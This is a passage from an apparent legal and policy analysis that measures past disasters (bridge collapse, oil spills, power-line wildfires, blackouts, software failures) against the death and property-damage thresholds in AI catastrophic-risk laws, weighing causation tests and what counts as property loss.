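The same calculation on $3.3 billion gives about $1.75 billion. Since $1.7 billion was a rough early guess, the collapse very probably crosses the property threshold, even with a deduction for age.

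In 2026, Maryland settled for $2.25 billion with the owner and manager of the Dali, the ship that hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge* calls this the largest single maritime property damage settlement in American history, though the state had also claimed for lost tolls, pollution and wider economic losses. The Justice Department puts the damage at $5 billion or more.

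### The five disasters compared

| Disaster | Deaths | Physical damage on the narrow reading | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | About $0.7 billion (over $3 billion today) | At least $1.7 billion |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | None in the grounding | Under $0.03 billion, plus the oiled shore | Over $4 billion |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | About $1 billion (about $1.4 billion today) | Over $65 billion |
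| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 from radiation; over 2,300 certified in the prefecture | About $9 billion for homes, land and belongings alone | About $160 billion |
| Key Bridge, 2024 | 6 | Roughly $1–4 billion | $5 billion or more |

Amounts are in the money of the time unless marked otherwise. Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and the Key Bridge cross only the property threshold, which none of the sixteen fires, collapses and explosions discussed earlier did. Total cost is a poor guide to physical damage. Deepwater Horizon cost at least ten times as much as the Key Bridge collapse but probably destroyed less property.

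### Are polluted water and lost fishing income property losses?

The American rule on lost income goes back to *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, a 1927 US Supreme Court case. A repair yard had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of use for two extra weeks. The ship's owners could sue the yard, but the company that had hired the ship could not recover its lost profits because the ship was not its property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning a loss that does not follow from physical harm to the claimant or the claimant's property.

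The rule bars recovery for "remote, purely economic harm", as quoted in The Daily Record's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). Judge James Bredar applied it to the Key Bridge collapse on August 25, 2026. He dismissed claims by dockers who had lost work, a sugar refiner and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. He also dismissed Baltimore's claims for lost tax revenue and extra road repairs. The city may still sue over a water main under the river, and Baltimore County may still sue over debris on its shoreline and in its waterways.

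Congress chose a different rule for oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which it passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Act lets "any claimant" recover profits lost because a spill harmed property or natural resources, whoever owns them. A Gulf hotel whose beach stayed clean could therefore claim against BP, while the Baltimore refiner got nothing from the owners of the *Dali*.

There is a case for counting natural resource losses. The Oil Pollution Act defines natural resources as land, fish, wildlife, water and similar things "belonging to, managed by, held in trust by" or otherwise controlled by a government. That is close to ownership, and a state that manages a fishery has plainly lost something if a spill destroys it. The AI laws also cover intangible property. Alaskan salmon permits, for example, sell for large sums, and their prices fell sharply after 1989.

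The equity exclusion also supports this side. Legislators had no need to exclude a fall in share value unless they thought that a fall in value could otherwise count as damage to property. A lawyer could argue that every other fall in value still counts.

The reason for the *Robins* rule also applies less here. According to Mondaq's *Old Rule, Same Implications*, judges adopted it to prevent almost limitless suits and keep liability predictable, accepting that it would sometimes deny compensation for foreseeable harm. The definition of catastrophic risk does not entitle anyone to compensation, so counting lost income would not expose a developer to thousands of claims.

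There is a case against counting all these losses as property damage. The Oil Pollution Act lists natural resources, real or personal property, subsistence use and lost profits as separate kinds of damage. Congress would not have needed four headings if "property" covered them all. BP also lists damage to property, lost profits and lost subsistence use separately in its accounts. Papers at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana show that Louisiana sued BP for damage to natural resources and, as a separate item, to state property.

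California's courts have also distinguished lost income from property damage. A gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked for almost four months from October 2015, and thousands of residents moved out temporarily. Local businesses sued for the income they lost as a result. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

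The drafting history of California's AI law also suggests that lost income doesn't count toward the billion-dollar threshold. An earlier version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, referred to a billion dollars in "damage to rights in money or property". The final text dropped "rights in money", the phrase that would most naturally have covered lost income.

Adding the crews' lost income to the lost value of the fishery would also count much of the same harm twice, because a fishing ground is valuable for the fish that people will catch there.

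The case against counting lost income as property damage is stronger. A fishing crew whose boat is intact has lost earnings, and calling those earnings intangible property would turn almost any economic harm into property damage. A fishing permit is more plausibly intangible property, but its price falls mainly because buyers expect smaller catches, so counting that fall would indirectly count lost income.

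Whether water pollution counts as property damage is less clear, and probably depends on who owns what was polluted. Wild fish in the open sea belong to nobody until someone catches them, but beaches and the beds of coastal waters usually have an owner, often a state. Baltimore County's surviving claim shows that a government can seek damages for physical harm to a shore it owns. On that basis, the oiled beaches of Prince William Sound count as damaged property, and whether the *Exxon Valdez* spill crosses a billion dollars depends on whether a judge values them at their cleanup cost or their market value.

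## Wildfires started by power lines

The damage from a wildfire that burns down a town is easier to value than the damage to an oiled beach, because houses have owners and insurers. Establishing what caused the harm is harder. Electrical equipment or power lines started nine of California's 20 most destructive wildfires, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026). But those fires also needed dry vegetation and usually a strong wind, and the losses depended on how people had built their houses and how quickly they could leave. For a disaster to count under the AI laws, a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the Camp, Lahaina and Eaton fires help show how large that contribution might have to be.

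### The Camp Fire: a worn hook on an old tower

On the morning of November 8, 2018, a hook broke on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission tower near Pulga, in northern California. The hook was nearly a century old, and decades of hanging in a windy canyon had worn it through, KPBS reported. The live cable it held swung against the steel tower, and the arc set fire to the vegetation below. State regulators faulted PG&E for failing over many years to inspect the tower close up, despite signs of possible problems, according to KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line* (2019).

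CBS News reported that strong wind blew embers a mile or more ahead of the flames. The fire reached Paradise, a town of about 26,000 people, within two hours. Embers lodged in vents, gutters and dry gardens, and burning houses ignited others nearby. Since 2008, California has required ember-resistant roofs, vents and walls on new houses in high-risk areas. An analysis by the McClatchy newspapers found that about half of the houses built after that date escaped damage, compared with 18% of older ones. The town had planned to evacuate one zone at a time, but the fire reached several zones almost at once, and cars jammed the few roads out.

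The fire killed 85 people and destroyed about 18,800 buildings. In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. Prosecutors did not charge the company over the remaining death, which was apparently a suicide as the fire approached. The fine was about $3.5 million.

The reinsurer Munich Re put the total loss at $16.5 billion, of which $12.5 billion was insured. Most of the insured loss was for buildings and their contents, so the property damage was many times the billion-dollar threshold. PG&E's estimate of more than $30 billion in liabilities is less useful here because it also covers fires from 2017.

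### Lahaina: a fire that started twice

On August 8, 2023, strong winds broke a Hawaiian Electric power line above Lahaina, a town on Maui. When power returned to the broken line at about 6:35 a.m., the line sparked and ignited dry grass. Firefighters contained that fire, watched the site for several hours and left shortly after 2 p.m. Within an hour, flames reappeared nearby, and the wind drove them through the town to the sea.

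Hawaiian Electric accepted that its line had started the morning fire. It argued that the afternoon fire was a separate one, because by then its lines in the area had carried no power for more than six hours. In October 2024, the Maui Fire Department and the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded instead that the two were one fire, because smouldering material from the morning had rekindled. The department classified the fire as accidental.

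The 2023 Lahaina fire killed 102 people. Hawaiian Electric, the county, the state, landowners and telecoms companies agreed to pay about $4 billion to settle claims, of which the utility's share was $1.99 billion. The other parties faced claims over overgrown land, the emergency response and overloaded poles, among other things. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much each had contributed to the disaster. The settlement also covers deaths and injuries, so it does not measure property damage. An early federal estimate put the cost of rebuilding at $5.5 billion, and estimates of the insured loss are around $3 billion. Both figures exceed the billion-dollar threshold for property damage.

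### Eaton: arcing on a line that had been idle since 1971

The Eaton fire started on the evening of January 7, 2025, in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. After 18 months, investigators concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower had caused the fire (Los Angeles County Fire Department, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports*, 2026).

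An idle line should not carry electricity. The likely sequence combines the investigators' findings with the allegations of the victims' lawyers:

1. The idle line ran parallel to live high-voltage lines. The lawyers allege that a surge on one of them created a magnetic field that briefly put current into the idle cable.
2. Grounding equipment should have carried that current safely into the earth. According to a court filing by the lawyers, the equipment was broken, and a part that needed four bolts had only one.
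3. Cameras recorded two arcs in quick succession, and hot metal fell into dry brush below the tower. The brush was burning within 12 seconds, according to Firehouse's *Arc from Tower Sparked Deadly '25 Eaton Fire, Probe Shows*.
4. Strong wind spread the fire. Gusts about half a mile from the tower reached 68 miles an hour just before the first flames and 85 within the next hour.

The filing also says that nobody had trimmed the brush under the tower since at least 2021. Edison says it kept the nearby lines live during the storm because conditions did not meet its criteria for cutting the power. An Edison spokeswoman said the company had never seen an idle transmission line start a fire. The victims' lawyers point to an Edison training video about a 2007 incident in which current from nearby equipment re-energised a line that crews had switched off for work, and the line started several fires.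 Edison says that case was different. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Key takeaways from investigation into Edison's role in the deadly Eaton fire* (2026), which also reports that the investigators cited eight legal violations but blacked out the details because of the district attorney's inquiry. That inquiry was still open in November 2026.

The cause of ignition is therefore close to settled, but Edison's legal liability isn't. In August 2026, Judge Laura Seigle tentatively refused to hold Edison liable for property losses without a trial. In October she also refused to clear Edison of liability without one, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). A jury trial should begin in January 2027.

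Edison has also tried to spread the blame by suing Los Angeles County and others over uncleared brush, late evacuation warnings and a shortage of water for firefighting. Seigle let the brush claim against the county proceed. She dismissed the claim over warnings because state law gives emergency agencies immunity, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Gets Mixed Rulings on Bid to Spread Blame for LA Wildfire* (2026). That dismissal doesn't settle whether late warnings cost lives. Edison says the first notices reached western Altadena more than nine hours after the fire began. An independent review for the fire department found that evacuation orders were not delayed, according to ABC7's *Independent report finds evacuation orders were not delayed during Eaton Fire* (2026).

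### Three tests of causation, applied to the Camp Fire

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The broken hook might fail this test. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, found that vegetation touching other PG&E lines had started a second fire near Concow, between Pulga and Paradise, which the first fire overran. If the hook had held, the second fire might have burned Paradise in the same wind. PG&E's network as a whole would still pass, since its lines started both fires.

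The but-for test also counts the wind, the dry brush and the jammed roads as causes of at least some of the deaths, because many of the victims would have lived if any one of these had been absent. The decision to leave the power on is another such cause. PG&E had warned customers of a possible shutoff that day, but its shutoff programme did not include lines of this voltage. According to a summary by BTW Media, the district attorney concluded that the line would otherwise have qualified, though he found no evidence that excluding such lines was itself criminal.

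Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly because of merging fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine had joined another fire before reaching the plaintiff's land. If either fire alone would have burned the land, neither was a but-for cause, and the owner could have recovered nothing under a but-for test. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a jury instruction that made the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

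California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The hook meets this test even if the second fire would also have reached Paradise. A poor evacuation could also be a substantial factor in some of the deaths without excusing PG&E. The wind would not excuse the company either, because strong winds are common in that canyon and a utility has to build for them.

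**Inverse condemnation.** California's constitution requires compensation when a public project takes or damages private property. The courts have extended this rule to private utilities, reasoning that everyone who benefits from the power supply should share the losses it causes. Southern California Edison's *Commitments and Contingencies* explains that a utility can owe compensation for property damage without fault if its equipment was a "substantial cause" of the fire. Claims for deaths and injuries still require proof of negligence.

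Since 2019, the doctrine has also required that the damage result from an inherent risk of the equipment as its owner designed, built or maintained it. Seigle questioned whether fire was an inherent risk of Edison's dormant line, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge questions insurers' inverse condemnation case against Edison*. Edison also argues that a line with no customers no longer serves the public. Neither argument would have helped PG&E, whose line was live and in use. The judge in PG&E's bankruptcy ruled in 2019 that the doctrine applied to the company.

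| Contributor to the Camp Fire's toll | But-for cause | Substantial factor | Inverse condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hook | Uncertain, because of the second fire | Yes | Yes, for property only |
| All PG&E lines together | Yes | Yes | Yes, for property only |
| Wind and dry vegetation | Yes | Do not excuse PG&E | Do not excuse PG&E |
| Older houses without ember protection | For some houses | Possibly, for those houses | Does not apply |
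| Slow evacuation | For some deaths | Possibly, for those deaths | Does not apply |

The substantial-factor test is the closest match to "materially contribute". The but-for test is too strict when two causes would each have been enough, and in other cases it does not separate important causes from trivial ones. Inverse condemnation covers only property and is meant to decide who should pay, but it does treat causing harm and being at fault as separate questions. The AI laws' definition does not mention negligence either, so a careful developer's model could still contribute materially to a disaster.

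Californians still disagree about who should pay for these fires. The state's utilities want a permanent cap on what their shareholders pay, including when the company was negligent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). They say the risk has damaged their credit ratings and will raise bills. Critics say a cap would weaken the utilities' incentive to prevent fires.

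In Lahaina, a power line started the fire, and firefighters later made the mistake of leaving before it rekindled. Their departure was a but-for cause of the disaster if a longer watch would have caught the rekindling. The power line was still a substantial factor, because crews sometimes miss smouldering material and rekindling is a foreseeable result of starting a fire.

### Are several fires in one windstorm one incident?

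The Eaton fire was one of several that broke out around Los Angeles in the same windstorm, a few hours after the Palisades fire started across the city. In November 2026, a federal jury convicted a man of arson for a fire he had lit on January 1. Prosecutors said it smouldered underground until the wind revived it on January 7 as the Palisades fire. They attributed 12 deaths and 6,837 destroyed structures to the fire and estimated the damage at $25 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

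The reinsurer Swiss Re treats the Eaton and Palisades fires as one catastrophe, with insured losses of $40 billion. This makes sense for insurers, whose contracts often group all wildfire losses in an area over a set number of hours. The AI laws, however, concern what a technology contributed, and Edison's equipment had nothing to do with the Palisades fire, so the two are separate incidents. Together they killed 31 people, so merging them would still not meet the fifty-death threshold.

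On February 7, 2009, during Australia's Black Saturday fires, a broken power line in the state of Victoria started the Kilmore East fire, which killed 119 people. About three hours later, another fire started at Murrindindi, tens of kilometres away, and killed 40. Police concluded that a power line had probably caused that one too, and the same company ran both lines. Kilmore East crosses the fifty-death threshold on its own, but Murrindindi crosses it only if the two fires count as one disaster.

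Under the rule suggested for the 737 MAX, events with a common cause are one incident unless somebody had a realistic chance to stop the later ones. These two fires had the same weather and operator, but the lines seem to have failed separately, so they are better counted as two. They would count as one if a single company failure had caused both, such as a control-system error that sent power into broken lines across the region.

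### The three fires scored

The Eaton fire plainly crosses the property threshold. Edison had recorded only $1.1 billion in remaining claims liabilities for it by June 2026, but Edison International's *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026) states that the company cannot yet estimate the total. RAND's *Why Quick Compensation Hasn't Replaced Eaton Fire Lawsuits* (2026) gives a better basis. Nearly 6,000 properties had a destroyed structure, and Edison's compensation programme valued the average claim for a destroyed home at $1.95 million. Some of that is for pain, distress and lost use. Even if only a tenth were for physical damage, the total would exceed the threshold:

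6,000 × $195,000 ≈ $1.2 billion

Whether the Eaton fire crosses the death threshold depends on which deaths count. Its 19 direct deaths are far below fifty. The estimate of about 440 excess deaths covers all of Los Angeles County in the four weeks from January 5, and the fire would cross the threshold if it accounted for 51 of them, or about 12%. That share is plausible because the fire was one of the two largest and sent smoke over a crowded city. But nobody appears to have divided the estimate between the fires, and a severe flu season could explain part of the excess. The Eaton fire does not meet the standard suggested for Vioxx, because it has no separate low estimate above fifty. Counting serious injuries along with direct deaths probably would not put it over the threshold either, because that would take 32 injuries and the official count appears to be in single figures.

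| Fire | Death line | Casualty line | Property line | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, 2018 | Yes (85) | Yes | Yes (most of $12.5 billion insured) | Yes ($16.5 billion) |
| Lahaina, 2023 | Yes (102) | Yes | Yes (about $3–5.5 billion) | Yes |
| Eaton, 2025 | No (19 direct); open if excess deaths count | Probably not | Yes (over $1 billion) | Yes |

The Camp and Lahaina fires cross both statutory thresholds, while the Eaton fire crosses only the property threshold. The Eaton fire destroyed several times as many buildings as the Lahaina fire but killed less than a fifth as many people, so the number of buildings destroyed does not explain the difference in deaths.

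## Power blackouts

A large blackout can kill people and destroy goods, but it spreads the harm thinly over millions of people. Most of the deaths look like ordinary illness or accidents, and most of the cost comes from work that people could not do. Whether a blackout crosses the fifty-death or billion-dollar threshold therefore depends heavily on estimates.

### The 2003 blackout: tall trees and a stalled alarm

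Shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under its main transmission lines. When a line touches a tree, current escapes to the ground and switches disconnect, or "trip", the line. Its power moves instantly to other lines and loads them more heavily.

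The timeline below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 15:05 | The first main line touches a tree and trips, at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same, at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same, at 93% |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line, now overloaded, trips and starts the cascade |
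| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

The cascade spread quickly because the protective equipment on many lines could not tell an overload from a short circuit. Each line that disconnected pushed more power onto the rest.

The alarm software was part of XA/21, a control system made by GE. Two processes in the software could try to use the same data at the same moment, a fault called a race condition. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault and had to slow the program down to reproduce it, according to The Register (2004).

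The alarm program stalled on one alarm and stopped processing the rest. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The server running the program then failed, and the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

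Whether the software contributed materially is debatable. GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that blamed its product, because operators at other monitoring points still had accurate data. NERC, the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, also rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blamed the decisions of people and organisations, such as the failure to cut back trees.

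Those are mostly arguments about fault, which does not decide whether the software contributed materially. A neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and the operator dismissed the call because his own system showed no problem. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour's notice of the first lost line. The task force calculated that they could have prevented the cascade by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. They might not have done so even with alarms, because the company had no automatic system for it and never tried to do it by hand. Still, the software fault was more than trivial, and a court could reasonably call it a substantial factor.

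### Ninety deaths in New York City, or six

The New York City health department attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in the city during the blackout with the number expected from 1987 to 2005 records, allowing for weather and season, and found about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%.

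The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists likely reasons. Lifts and subways stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs and walk. Ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies closed.

The 90 extra deaths were a 28% increase, which implies that about 320 people would normally have died in that time. Random variation in a count of 320 is about 18, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Anderson and Bell still gave a wide range, 12% to 41%, for the rise in deaths from disease, and at 12% there would be only about 40 extra deaths. That narrowly fails the test suggested for Vioxx, under which even the low estimate should exceed fifty. But New York City had only about a sixth of the people who lost power, so the toll for the whole blackout very probably crosses the fifty-death threshold.

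### How economists price a blackout

The usual method multiplies the electricity that customers did not receive by what each unit was worth to them:

cost = energy not supplied × value of lost load

The value of lost load is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. It is far higher than the price on their bills, because a factory without power loses a day's production and saves only the cost of the electricity. ICF Consulting used this value days after the 2003 blackout, first estimating the energy not supplied in megawatt-hours. An American home uses roughly one megawatt-hour a month.

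| Period | Power missing | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 hours | 61,800 megawatts | 247,200 megawatt-hours |
| Next 10 hours | 30,900 megawatts | 309,000 megawatt-hours |
| Remaining 58 hours | Falling from 15,450 to 1,000 megawatts | 362,600 megawatt-hours |
| Total | | 918,800 megawatt-hours |

The average retail price in the region was $93 per megawatt-hour. The firm valued lost electricity at 80 to 120 times that price, or $7,440 to $11,160:

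- low: 918,800 × $7,440 ≈ $6.8 billion
- high: 918,800 × $11,160 ≈ $10.3 billion

The multiple is the weak point because it rests largely on the New York blackout of 1977, which cost an estimated 121 times the price of the undelivered electricity. Rioters looted and burned hundreds of shops in 1977 but very few in 2003, so the multiple may be too high.

Other methods gave lower figures. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, added up lost earnings and other losses and estimated $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion. The official range of $4 billion to $10 billion comes from *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004) by ELCON, a trade group for large electricity users. That paper compiled these estimates, so the official range does not independently confirm them.

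### Spoiled food and lost output

Even the lowest of these totals is several times the billion-dollar threshold, but most of the money is lost output. ELCON gives the consultancy's breakdown:

| Part of the cost | Amount | Property damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income of workers and investors | $4.2 billion | No |
| Costs to utilities | $1–2 billion | Only repairs to equipment |
| Lost or spoiled goods | $0.38–0.94 billion | Yes |
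| Extra government spending | $0.015–0.1 billion | No |

Meat that thaws in a freezer during a blackout is damaged property, but an idle factory's lost production is pure economic loss, which probably does not count under the AI laws. New York City's comptroller made a similar distinction, the World Socialist Web Site, WSWS (2003), reported. He put spoiled food in the city at $250 million and unsold goods and services at $800 million, though shops still owned the goods they failed to sell.

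A list of outage costs by PNNL, a US government laboratory, also includes damage to equipment and electronic data. Both would probably count as property damage, but neither seems to have been large in 2003. Most of the power plants shut down automatically before anything broke.

Spoiled goods therefore made up about a tenth of the cost, less than a billion dollars at the time. American prices have risen by about 80% since then, so the same losses today would be roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion. A repeat of the 2003 blackout could fall on either side of the billion-dollar property threshold.

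### Winter Storm Uri: gas and power failed together

In February 2021, an exceptional cold spell in Texas raised demand for heating while it disabled the equipment that supplied it. Most Texan power plants burn natural gas, and the gas industry itself needs electricity. Each failure made the other worse:

1. Water that comes up with the gas froze in wells and pipes, and the state's gas production fell by almost half.
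2. Instruments and pipes froze at power plants of every type, and many gas-fired plants also ran short of fuel.
3. Early on February 15, the grid came within minutes of an uncontrolled collapse. Its operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers, up to 20,000 megawatts at the worst point.
4. Some of those cuts hit gas wells and processing plants whose owners had never registered them as essential, so even less gas reached the power plants.

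Texas could import little electricity because its grid has only a few low-capacity connections to the rest of the country. The power cuts lasted almost three days. The risk was foreseeable, since federal investigators had recommended protecting power plants against cold after a similar failure in 2011, but Texas had left such protection largely voluntary.

The state health department counted 246 deaths. Insurance Journal reported that 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses made worse by events such as interrupted dialysis, 22 on icy roads and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Most of the road deaths had nothing to do with the blackout, and some of the people who froze might have died even with the power on. But the blackout crosses the fifty-death threshold if it contributed to a quarter of the deaths from cold, illness and carbon monoxide. University of Houston researchers found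 that about two-thirds of Texans lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours, so the blackout probably contributed to a much larger share of those deaths.

The state's count is probably too low. The health department included a death only if a medical certifier had linked it to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). BuzzFeed News compared all deaths with the number expected and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people, with a range of 426 to 978. That was four or five times the state's figure of 151 at the time (The Texas Tribune, 2022). BuzzFeed's method also could not separate deaths caused by the blackout from those caused by the cold, but the low end of its range is more than eight times the fifty-death threshold.

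Published cost figures differ by a factor of ten because they cover different things.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas insurers' claims | Over $10 billion | Insured losses in Texas, mostly damaged homes |
| NOAA, the US weather and climate agency | About $24 billion | Direct losses from the storm in all affected states |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas | $80–130 billion | Direct and indirect losses in Texas, an early estimate |

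The insurers' figure is the best guide to property damage. Pipes froze and burst in unheated houses, flooding them. Some would have burst even with the power on, because many Texan houses have little insulation. If a tenth of the claims came from houses that froze because the power was off, the blackout caused about a billion dollars of property damage, and the real share was almost certainly higher than a tenth.

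The value-of-lost-load method misses this damage. Texans went without roughly a million megawatt-hours, only slightly more than customers lost in 2003. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the figure Texas then used for its electricity market, the loss comes to about $9 billion. Yet the insured damage was at least ten times the value of the goods spoiled in 2003, because losing a megawatt-hour does much more harm to a house in freezing weather than on a warm August afternoon.

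### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, in mild weather. The failure took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, called the blackout the first of its kind. In 2003, voltages fell as lines failed, but in Spain they rose too high. Power plants disconnect themselves above a set voltage to protect their equipment. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and made the next plant more likely to disconnect.

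In its final report, published in March 2026, the association's expert panel blamed several interacting factors, including voltage and power swings across the grid, weak voltage control and rapid reductions in output by some generators. It described a "perfect storm", as Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews. Critics had blamed Spain's reliance on wind and solar power, but the government and some experts disputed this. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Several of these factors could qualify at once under the substantial-factor test.

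Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, four of them from fires or carbon monoxide. Two groups of researchers then looked for excess deaths.

| Study | Area and period | Excess deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-García and colleagues | Spain, 3 days | 147 | −35 to 330 |
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Spain, 3 days | 167 | 28 to 300 |
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Spain, 7 days | 72 | −202 to 319 |
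| Konstantinoudis and Riou | Portugal, 3 days | 6 | −65 to 73 |

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system but could not determine whether the blackout had caused the increase in deaths. Eleven of the 162 dates examined in comparable weeks of six years had higher three-day excess deaths than the blackout.

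The later analysis, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), adjusted for temperature, public holidays and other factors. It placed most of the excess deaths among people over 84, while the first study placed most among those aged 65 to 84.

The excess had largely disappeared after a week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that the blackout may have killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. A court could still count those deaths, because the law normally treats hastening a death as causing it. More seriously, the excess may have been due to chance. Spain normally has about 3,480 deaths in three days, and that number varies randomly by about 59. The best estimates are above fifty, but the low ends of their ranges are not, so the blackout fails the stricter test.

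All the cost estimates are well above a billion dollars. Spain's employers' federation put the loss at about €1.6 billion, or $1.8 billion, and analysts at the bank RBC put it at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. The value-of-lost-load method gives a similar result. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, so if supply had returned at a steady pace, customers would have gone without about 240,000 megawatt-hours. At the values used for 2003, that loss would be $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion, or roughly $3 billion to $5 billion at today's prices.

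Little of this was property damage. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at €100 million to €300 million. Insurance does not cover everything that spoiled, but uninsured damage would have to be several times the insured losses to bring the total to a billion dollars.

### The three blackouts scored

Each blackout is easy to treat as a single incident because one grid failure caused it, even though some deaths came days later.

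| Blackout | Death line | Casualty line | Property line | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2003 | Probably (about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone) | Probably | No at the time; open at today's prices | Yes ($4–10 billion) |
| Texas, 2021 | Yes (246 certified, including some not due to the blackout) | Yes | Yes (most of over $10 billion insured) | Yes |
| Iberia, 2025 | Open (8 confirmed; about 150–170 excess deaths in Spain) | Open | Probably not | Yes (about $2–5 billion) |

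Only the Texas blackout clearly crosses both statutory thresholds, and the weather caused part of that harm. A defendant could argue that the storm would have killed people and burst pipes even if the power had stayed on. That would reduce the harm attributed to the grid, but probably not below fifty deaths or a billion dollars. In the other two cases the grid failed on an ordinary spring or summer day, so a defendant could not blame the weather, but the harm was much smaller.

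## Software failures and automated trading crashes

Software contributed to several of the disasters above, through MCAS on the 737 MAX, the stalled alarm program before the 2003 blackout and Volkswagen's emissions code. The failures in this section are the closest precedents for harm by an AI model, because in most of them software acted faster than anyone could check it. None killed more than fifty people. Several cost over a billion dollars, but mostly in lost output, compensation or falling share prices, which the property threshold excludes.

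### Ariane 5: a number that did not fit

On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The guidance software had tried to convert a measure of horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, so the conversion failed and the guidance unit shut down.

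The backup unit could not take over, because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The engineers had protected similar conversions against this error, and the failed calculation was not needed after lift-off.

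The Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996 carried four scientific satellites and no people. Bad.Technology, a website about software failures, puts the loss at $500 million in *Ariane 5 Rocket Explodes 37 Seconds After Launch Due to Integer Overflow*, while other accounts put it at about $370 million. American prices have slightly more than doubled since 1996, so the higher figure would be just over $1 billion today and the lower one about $0.8 billion. The roughly $7 billion that Europe had spent developing the rocket doesn't count toward the loss, because the designs survived.

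### Therac-25: six overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which stood between the beam and the patient. The software had to match the strength of the beam to the position of the target, and it could fail to do so as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the machine began setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds.
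2. The operator noticed the mistake and changed the entry to "e" for electrons within those eight seconds.
3. One part of the program registered the change and moved the target away. Another part missed it and kept the beam at X-ray strength.
4. The full beam hit the patient directly.

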